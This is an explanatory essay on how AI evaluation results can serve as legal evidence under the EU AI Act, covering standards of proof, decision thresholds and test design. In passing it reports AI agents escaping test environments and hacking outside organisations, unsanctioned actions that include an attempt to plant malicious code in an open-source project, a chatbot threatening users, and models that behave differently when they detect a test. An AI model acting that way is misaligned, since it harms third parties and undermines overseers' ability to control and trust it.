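# Evidence and Due Process When AI Evaluations Ground Binding Decisions

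## What changes when a test result becomes the basis for an order

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its protections can stop it from doing. Researchers designed most of today's evaluations to learn about new models, and developers use them when deciding whether a model is ready for release. Governments now run evaluations too, and in some places they can base a binding decision on the result. A binding decision is an official act with legal force, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a model from the market, or a condition on its deployment. It applies to the provider, the firm that develops the model or places it on the market. The provider can challenge the decision in court, where a judge may ask questions about the test that readers of a research paper usually wouldn't.

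### One result, six uses

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator builds a copy of a small company's computer network, hides a marked file on a server and instructs an AI model to break in and fetch it. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. This is a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can perform a task with the help of good prompts, tools and effort. Testers call the format "capture the flag". The British government's AI Security Institute was already using it extensively in 2024, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

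The figure of 12 depends partly on elicitation, the work an evaluator does to bring out a model's full ability, such as rewording prompts, adding software tools, training the model further on similar tasks, and switching off its protections. The model might have succeeded only three times with less of this work, or twenty times with more. A safeguard evaluation instead measures how well the protections around a model block harmful requests. The same model might refuse all 40 times when an ordinary customer asks. Evaluators also use expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, and human uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

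Suppose the evaluator reports a test result only to the developer. The developer can repeat the test, dispute the result, strengthen a filter or do nothing. Nobody has to prove anything, and a mistaken result wastes a few days of engineers' time.

Publication can hurt the developer, because customers and competitors read that its model can attack networks. The developer will want to know which version the evaluator tested and whether the wording is fair. But the report still does not have to meet a legal test, and a developer that dislikes it can publish a reply.

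The legal process usually begins with an information request. Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and explanations. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings. At this stage the 12 successes are only a reason for the request, and the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

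The authority must show more to impose a deployment condition, such as requiring the provider to offer the model only with a filter against hacking requests. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Article 93 requires the authority to identify non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The authority therefore has to give reasons why the test result meets this legal condition. For example, the model may have succeeded in attacking a mock network, perhaps with no defenders on watch. Whether that indicates it could attack a real network is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

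Market withdrawal comes under the same article but does far more damage. The provider loses its sales, and businesses that built products on the model lose their supply. A court reviewing the order would ask why a filter or restricted access would not have been enough. An authority that will not wait for that argument to finish may issue an interim measure, which is an urgent, temporary order made before the case is fully proved. Urgent action has already been taken, in the June 2026 order against models from the US developer Anthropic.

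A fine depends on the provider's past conduct, so the authority needs evidence of what the provider knew and did, as well as a test result. According to Mondaq, a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, whereas 12 successes in 40 attempts are a fact about the model. A provider that had found the same weakness, documented it and built a working filter may have done everything the law requires. One that released the model without testing it may have broken the law even if all 40 attempts had failed.

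### The legal terms

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be to support a decision. Suppose a law allowed an order only against models that succeed in more than 25 per cent of attempts. Twelve successes in 40 attempts is 30 per cent, which is above the threshold. But if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent, and much of that range is below the threshold. An authority that must show only that the model is more likely than not above the threshold has a decent case with these results. If the law demands near-certainty, the authority will lose unless it runs more attempts.

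Before fining a firm, an EU authority sends it preliminary findings, which set out the case against it in writing. The right to be heard lets the firm answer that case before an adverse decision. Access to the file lets it see the evidence the authority holds, which for a test result might include the prompts, the scoring rules and the records of the 28 failures. In judicial review, which follows the decision, a court examines whether the decision was lawful and properly supported. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, reproduced in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the procedure up to the decision for general-purpose models.

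### Research and evidence

A researcher running an evaluation wants to learn quickly. If a better method turns up halfway through, the researcher switches to it, and the write-up focuses on whatever proved interesting. An authority building a case needs to answer one question, using a method it chose before seeing the results, and defend each step to a reader looking for flaws.

The AI Security Institute's 2024 account shows how much these aims can differ even when the testers are careful. The Institute planned its work in tiers, starting with automated tests that took a few days. Only a surprising result led to one or two weeks of manual work, and then possibly to several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps a human uplift study. This is a good way to use scarce time before a release. But the Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and it thought the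 science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Evaluation has advanced considerably since then, but the aims the Institute described are still recognisably those of a research team.

The Institute's practice of preregistration would help in court. Before it received access to a model, it wrote down its methods, baselines, scoring rules and the expected form of its results. It left out the final prompts, tool set-ups and model settings because testers had to tune those to each model. A provider's lawyer would therefore ask how many prompts the evaluator had tried before finding the one that produced 12 successes. Part of the answer is that the Institute kept the tasks used for tuning separate from the tasks that counted, so that tuning could not inflate the score.

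Secrecy is harder to reconcile with due process. Evaluators rely on held-out test questions, which they keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them, and the Institute wanted developers to trust its results without learning its full method. That is reasonable in a research partnership, but a firm facing a fine has a much stronger claim to see how the authority reached its result.

Courts will also care about reproducibility, meaning that another competent tester using the same model and method gets a consistent result. Providers update their models often, so a later check is possible only if someone has kept a model snapshot, an identified version of the model with its settings and safeguards. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may also change the model's behaviour. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it has detected a test,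 but a provider could also argue that its model attacked the mock network only because it detected that the task was an exercise.

Evidence that meets legal standards is not always better research. A test method fixed in spring may miss what a model can do by autumn, once users have found new tools and prompts for it. An authority that freezes its tests to satisfy a judge may therefore end up proving something that is no longer true.

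### Who can act on a result in December 2026

The European Commission has the fullest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, including the Article 55 duty on providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue does not settle. If documents are not enough, Christoph explains, Article 92 allows the Commission to test a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. It can also run such tests after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 outside experts. A provider can offer commitments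 to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission first used the new powers in late August to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) date the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but at least some were sent earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August with confirmation from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they guard against theft of a model by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright and training data.

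Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a firm that doesn't answer a request can expect another, and only then risks a fine. Published accounts disagree on how large that fine could be. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 per cent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for failures involving information and access, and 3 per cent or €15 million for other breaches. Mondaq applies the higher ceiling to both and says the lower figures apply to providers of AI systems, under a different article. Mondaq's reading is better because Article 101, which governs fines on model providers, contains a single ceiling.

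A more serious matter began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both firms gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November it also asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen conceded the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings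 against both firms, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these events. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers cited by Constantin say the exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could still act by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a model's behaviour in the developer's own tests, which is some of the most vivid evidence about it, may be of little use against the provider.

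Staffing may limit the Commission as much as the law does. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. Christoph cites a study that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute can test AI models but cannot order companies to change them, since it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. In August 2026 it published a report on its own cyber evaluations, in which agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. According to Wright's summary, 17 of these were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The other two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Institute had tested with the model's cyber filters off. The Institute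 contained the activity within about an hour and told the public.

At the federal level, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models mostly through voluntary arrangements with developers, and a poor result does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything. Some states impose firmer duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. State attorneys general enforce them in court. Under such laws, an evaluation is likely to matter indirectly, as evidence that a developer broke its own published framework or misdescribed a risk.

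Elsewhere, binding powers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, surveyed the EU and 19 countries, excluding the United States and China. It found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Six were in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, put a testing duty on the model's developer. The paper's abstract attributes such a duty only to the EU, perhaps because the Korean law addresses "AI business operators", which include deployers as well as developers. Bills in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would add to the number, but none has passed.

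The count of binding texts understates the pressure on firms in some countries. A Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Still, they found that among the 11 jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU's can act on its findings. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Most provisions that call for safety testing name the test but not the benchmark, the threshold or what would count as failing.

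## Fixing what must be proved and how strongly

The EU's AI Act sets no test score above which a model becomes unlawful, so an official with a worrying result has to choose a decision and then work out which facts would support it. A fine depends on the provider's conduct, whereas an order to reduce a systemic risk or take a model off the market requires evidence about the harm the model could do.

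### What the Commission may do

The European Commission does not have to suspect a breach to send an information request. The Commission's *Article 91* covers the documents that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The power does not extend to questions that have no bearing on a duty in the Act.

Article 92 of the *EU AI Act* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, but only if the answers to information requests were insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, and then it does not have to ask for documents first. Such an investigation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel. Article 90 allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Suspicion is enough because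 an alert only starts an inquiry.

*Article 93* then lets the European Commission take three kinds of measure, all "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can demand steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". And it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

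The rule on risk reduction requires an Article 92 evaluation. A published benchmark or a report from the UK's AI Security Institute can give the Commission a reason to evaluate a model, but on a plain reading of the rule it cannot replace that evaluation.

Withdrawal, the most damaging measure, has no condition of its own beyond "necessary and appropriate". Christoph reads the whole article as requiring non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. Recital 164, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives that reading some support by presenting withdrawal as a way to enforce providers' obligations. (Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* reproduces the recital.) *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could withdraw or recall models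 "in extreme cases and where necessary". An official would be unwise to order a withdrawal on less evidence than the Act requires for a filter.

Article 93 uses the word "request" for measures, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to carry out an Article 93 measure and refusing access to a model. All four require intent or negligence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to act from the conduct, or from its end if it continued. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can fine a provider for withholding access even if the model turns out to be harmless, and it is much easier to prove that a provider refused access than that a model is dangerous.

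### Why a dangerous score is not a breach

The 12 successes in 40 attempts do not prove a breach of Article 55, because the article does not require providers to build a model that fails hacking tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the full text, which requires providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Recital 115 allows for a serious incident that happens "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", and then calls for a prompt report.

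The score becomes evidence of a breach when the Commission compares it with what the provider did. If the provider's own evaluation found no hacking ability but the Commission found it in two days with publicly available tools, the difference suggests that the provider's methods fell short of the state of the art. If the provider found the ability and relied on a filter, the Commission needs a safeguard evaluation of the filter and records showing why the provider thought it adequate. It also needs dates, because negligence depends on what the provider knew or should have known at the time. A sound assessment at release may not be enough, since the European Commission's *Recital 114* says providers should keep assessing risks throughout a model's life.

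The cases that the Commission is planning against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on this kind of evidence. Article 55 partly supports the theory of failed risk assessment that Bloomberg's sources described, because it covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. It does not settle the dispute over the research exemption. The Commission could also look at incident tracking. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that companies had filed incident reports but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, activity logs would be the useful evidence, and the agents' scores on a hacking test would add little.

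The Commission would normally bear the burden of proving a breach, but Article 55 makes providers partly responsible for showing that they comply. They may rely on an approved code of practice to do so, and a provider that meets a European harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class must also make that argument itself, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. No court has yet decided whether the Commission could fine a provider simply because its explanation was unconvincing.

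In a risk case the Commission must establish different facts. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The 12 successes are evidence of capability. The Commission would still need evidence that attackers could get past the model's filter, that the model could defeat real, actively defended networks, and that the harm could spread widely. It would not have to show that an attack had already happened or that the provider was at fault.

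### How convincing the evidence must be

The Act does not say which standard of proof governs a fine or a withdrawal. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets one for urgent interim measures, which require a prima facie finding of an infringement. Such a finding rests on evidence that would be sufficient if the other side had no answer to it. The Regulation's strictest wording applies to providers. An independent expert can be removed if a provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

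Preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in American civil cases, means that a claim is more likely true than false. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the US Supreme Court also applied it to disciplinary proceedings at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the penalty could end a career. The EU's Court of Justice adopted much the same test in *CK Telecoms* (2023) for mergers, where the European Commission has to predict how a deal will affect competition.

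Substantial evidence is a standard American courts use to review an agency's findings. A court upholds a finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate to support it, even if the judge disagrees. The same record may contain substantial evidence for opposite conclusions, so the agency must first decide which to accept, usually on a preponderance of the evidence.

EU law requires stronger proof for fines. Competition cases are probably the nearest model for Article 101. In those cases, the Commission needs precise and consistent evidence that supports a firm conviction that the infringement took place, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The courts require this because the presumption of innocence applies when a company faces heavy fines. Judges do not put a percentage on this standard, but it is clearly well above 50.

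A standard of proof applies to a particular claim, and in a risk case the claim may be about a probability. An official can be almost certain that a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. "Serious and substantiated concern" seems to require good evidence of a risk, but not proof that harm will follow. EU courts take a similar view of the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before scientists have settled how large a risk is. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the court did not require full proof of the risk but ruled out measures based on conjecture.

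### The costs of being wrong

Decision theory offers a way to work out how probable a danger must be before an order makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, C1 the cost of a wrongful order against a safe model, and C2 the cost of wrongly leaving a dangerous model alone. An order has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Inaction has an expected cost of *p* × C2. The order is the cheaper choice when

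*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrongful order does 100 units of harm and wrongful inaction does 900, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the preponderance standard. If the wrongful order is nine times as harmful as wrongful inaction, the threshold is 90 per cent.

The official then needs a value for *p*. If 5 per cent of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models flags 40 of the 50. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, it flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is about 30 per cent. This is much lower than the 80 per cent catch rate because there are so many more safe models to flag by mistake.

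Thirty per cent is well above the 10 per cent threshold, so the result justifies a precautionary order. Issuing orders against all 135 models would cause a needless loss of 95 × 100 = 9,500 units, while issuing none would cause a loss of 40 × 900 = 36,000. Even so, seven in ten of the orders would be against safe models.

A 30 per cent probability is far too low to justify a fine. It also concerns the model, whereas a fine should depend on the provider's conduct.

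The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models were to begin with. With the same test, the probabilities are:

| Dangerous before the test | Dangerous if flagged | Dangerous if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

If only 1 per cent of models are dangerous, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is still below the 10 per cent threshold. If half are dangerous, that probability is above the threshold even for a model that passes the test. The test cannot change the decision in either case.

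More testing can help. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 30 per cent would rise to about 77 per cent, and a third flag would raise it to about 96 per cent. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent, and two tests built on the same mock network may well share a flaw.

The threshold also depends on the order. Suppose a wrongful withdrawal costs 400, because customers lose a product they rely on. The threshold becomes 400/1,300, or about 31 per cent, and a single flag no longer quite meets it.

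The formula simplifies the decision by treating every model as either safe or dangerous and assuming that the order works. If attackers can switch to an equally capable model, a withdrawal prevents less harm, and C2 should include only the harm that the order would prevent. The formula also compares only two options, although the official could try a milder measure or spend another month testing. Nobody knows whether the 5 per cent figure is right, because there is no large set of past models reliably sorted into safe and dangerous. The test's error rates may also change once providers train against the test or models learn to recognise it.

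Very large losses can make the test irrelevant. If the loss from wrongful inaction were 99,900 instead of 900, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent. The official should then restrict even models that passed, since about 1 per cent of those are dangerous. The formula also adds the provider's losses to the public's as if one person bore them all. The law doesn't treat them that way, since it would not allow a fine on an innocent firm just because it would deter others.

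### The dispute over waiting for evidence

People also disagree about how much evidence AI policy in general should require. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high evidentiary standard leads governments to neglect some risks and can make it harder to learn about them. They quote several people on the other side. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, he said regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate them. A provider could make the same objection to the 5 per cent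 in the example above.

Decisions against individual companies give another reason to require strong proof. Withdrawing a product from the market can ruin its provider before anyone discovers that the test was wrong. The public is also more likely to blame a regulator for failing to prevent a disaster than for keeping a useful product off the market, so officials may be tempted to overestimate danger.

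Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is already biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. Five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

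The historical examples are weaker than they look, because all of them concern dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test would also count false alarms. Undisclosed industry ties are a good reason to check an argument, but they do not refute it.

The point about disclosure is stronger, especially in enforcement, where the provider holds the logs, the internal test results and the unreleased versions of the model. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice to companies against writing down dangers that an opposing lawyer might later find. If missing evidence always helped the provider, it would have an incentive not to look for dangers. This is a good argument for fining firms that withhold information, but not for assuming that the missing records would have proved a breach.

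The two sides disagree less about individual measures. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring risk assessments and incident reports. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. In the passage they quote, Bommasani's group also applies its high standard only to highly committal policy. On either view, the Commission should need strong evidence for a withdrawal and much less for an information request.

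### How much testing a regulator may demand

Testing imposes its own burdens, and the EU principle of proportionality limits what the Commission can impose. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) draw on workshops convened by the AI Office to work out what the principle might mean for model evaluations. Many of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. They focus on evaluations that providers must carry out, but the principle also binds the Commission when it does its own testing.

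Under this principle, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable evaluation provides useful information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest that it should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test that nearly every new model passes is no longer sensitive enough, even if it was a year earlier.

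An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome test would provide the same information. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the provider's business. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but access can extend to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. An official who wants the weights should therefore be able to explain why testing through the ordinary customer interface would not answer the question.

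The final step is to weigh the information against the burden. A riskier model justifies more demanding tests, and the same test may burden a small provider more than a large one. Mougan and colleagues would also consider whether a provider caused its own difficulties. A firm that objects to having only a week for testing has a weaker case if it chose the launch date.

They illustrate the approach with three tests of whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model the relevant sections of code, so a failure is informative but a success is only a weak sign of risk. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but costs more to set up and run. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and move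 to the others only if signs of higher risk appeared.

The earlier arithmetic shows why this sequence makes sense. Suppose a cheap screening test catches 98 per cent of dangerous models but also flags half of the safe ones. Of the same 1,000 models, it would flag 49 dangerous and 475 safe ones. A flagged model would have about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous, just below the threshold for an order but high enough to justify a closer look. The other 476 models could skip the expensive test, although one of them would be dangerous. If the 524 flagged models were then given the test from the earlier example, and its errors were independent of the first test's, a model flagged by both would have about a 45 per cent chance of being dangerous.

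Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives a regulator good reason to continue until it has adequate confidence in its estimate of the risk, but they do not say how much confidence is adequate. Their case study compares the three methods qualitatively and does not measure how much information each provides for its cost. They describe the final choice as a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Until researchers publish such measurements, a provider's best argument against an expensive test will be to name a cheaper one that would give the Commission as much information.

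## Designing a test that answers the legal question

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, had an unusually easy test to design in its 2025 case against Workado, a firm that sold a tool for telling AI-generated text from human writing. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado advertised more than 98 per cent accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. Its customers submitted marketing copy, but the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53 per cent of the time, a figure the FTC's press release attributes to independent testing.

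The published figure covers only AI-generated texts, so it doesn't quite show that the tool "did no better than a coin toss", as the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said. But even if the tool never mislabelled human writing, it would be right only about 76 per cent of the time on an even mix of human and AI-generated texts, far below the advertised 98 per cent.

The FTC also alleged that Workado had no reliable evidence when it made its claim, a charge the agency could prove without testing the tool. *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, cites the complaint's allegation that Workado had neither trained the model nor checked its accuracy. Workado settled, so no court examined the 53 per cent figure. The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bars accuracy claims that lack "competent and reliable evidence".

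Workado had made a claim about particular kinds of text, a tester could know who or what had written each one, and the advertisement set the threshold. The phrase "systemic risk" doesn't specify what to test, how to establish the correct answers, or what threshold to apply. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the gap as a missing measuring instrument, since risk-based laws rely on an acceptable level of risk without defining it in measurable terms. An official who wants to use a test result has to supply the definition, and the provider can challenge each choice the official makes.

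### From the statute to a claim

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a success rate alone does not measure risk. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which *Article 3* defines as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The 12 successes in 40 attempts on the mock company network are weak evidence of systemic risk if an old model that anyone can download succeeds 11 times. The official should therefore run the same test on older models.

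The official must also choose a type of harm. The European Union's *Recital 110* mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, among others. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice is more specific. It lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under cyberattacks it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, which suits the mock network well. But the code is voluntary, and a provider that has not signed it can reply that only the Act defines systemic risk.

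The next step is to write a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "This version of the model, as supplied to customers and run in a freely available agent program, breaks into a small company's unmonitored network in more than 25 per cent of attempts." If the evaluator switched off the model's filter, the 12 successes do not prove this claim. The official must either rerun the test on the version that customers use or reword the claim.

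An opponent will look for a gap between the claim and the conclusion the official draws from it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from hiring. A model accurately predicts how long employees will stay, managers interpret a low score as a lack of diligence, and the employer rejects the applicant. Nobody has measured diligence or shown that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The paper proposes a "Validity Case", a document that states the exact claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the assumptions and the limits of its use. The proposal is for AI systems that judge people, so it applies to frontier models only by analogy. The analogy is close here, because an official who moves from "breaks into a small company's network" to "threatens critical infrastructure" makes the same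 kind of leap as the managers.

### From a threat to a threshold

A threat scenario links the claim to the harm. In this example, a criminal with no hacking experience buys a subscription, breaks into a company, locks its files and demands a ransom. Others copy the method until attacks disrupt hospitals and suppliers in several countries. The code calls for signatories to write such scenarios. They can be as precise about the attacker as the code's glossary, which describes one class of outsider who might try to steal a model as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

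*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that they have considered every relevant threat. That assumption is hard to defend for a provider that claims its model is safe, because a single missed route to harm defeats the claim. An authority that claims a model is dangerous needs only one credible route, but it needs evidence for each step. The mock network tests the break-in but provides no evidence that criminals would copy the method or that the attacks would reach a hospital.

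The evaluator then chooses tasks to stand in for the dangerous activity, because testing it on a real hospital isn't allowed. Barnett and Thiergart call these proxy tasks and explain that failing one is reassuring when a model would need the ability to do it in order to do the dangerous activity. If a model could also get into the hospital's network by tricking an employee into revealing a password, failure on the mock network would prove little. They are concerned with claims of safety. An authority claiming that a model is dangerous needs the opposite relationship, in which success on the proxy task makes success in the real world likely. Easy tasks are therefore better for clearing a model, and hard, realistic ones are better for proving a case against it.

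A provider can also argue that the tasks measure something other than hacking ability. Mukundan and colleagues say a test must separate the competence in question from influences such as familiarity. If the model's training data included a guide to a similar practice network, some of the 12 successes may reflect memory. The evaluator can check by changing the network's layout and software and testing the model again. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem with automated driving, where an accurate count of disengagements (when the automated system hands back control) does not by itself show how safe the car is. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that consistent scoring is secondary if a benchmark does not measure what the regulation requires.

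Even a good laboratory measure of hacking ability may not predict how well a model can hack real companies. Under the code, evaluators should document how the test environment differs from the real one. The claim above covers only unmonitored networks, so the official doesn't have to prove anything about defenders. But this also means the claim covers fewer potential victims, and the provider may argue that they are too few for a systemic risk.

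The same test can give different results under different scoring rules. Suppose the evaluator tests the customer version and records 12 successes, 18 failed attempts and 10 refusals. The success rate is 30 per cent if the claim is about what customers can do, because refusals then count as failures. If the claim is about the model's underlying ability, the refusals are missing data, and the rate among the other 30 attempts is 40 per cent. The code's evaluation teams are supposed to look for refusals and software bugs that make a model seem less capable than it is. They should also look for undeserved successes, such as a model finding the file's contents in a log the testers left behind instead of breaking in to get them.

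An attacker may also get more than one try. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time. The figure would be lower if some networks were beyond the model's ability. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the records could report 30, 40 or 83 per cent, so the evaluator has to choose it beforehand.

The threshold also needs a reason. Suppose the official expects criminals to make 2,000 attempts a year, and existing tools succeed 5 per cent of the time, causing 100 break-ins. If the official judges 400 additional break-ins to be a significant harm, the threshold is 500 in 2,000, or 25 per cent. The provider's strongest challenge would be to the estimate of 2,000 attempts. If criminals would make only 1,000, the model would have to succeed 45 per cent of the time to cause 400 additional break-ins,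 and a result of 30 per cent would be well below the threshold.

No formula can determine whether 400 break-ins are too many. Mukundan and colleagues reject a universal accuracy threshold. They want assessors to justify the required evidence based on the claim, how severe errors would be, whether they can be reversed and what alternatives exist. Where feasible, assessors should also set the standard before testing. Otherwise, after seeing a result of 30 per cent, an official could set the limit at 25 so that the system fails, or a provider could set it at 35 so that it passes.

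Providers that sign the code also have to set thresholds by defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. A template from METR, which evaluates frontier models, bases its sample tier for cyber offence on how sophisticated an attack the model can carry out on its own. Someone still has to turn "sophisticated" into tasks and scores. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk they will accept, but that setting the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

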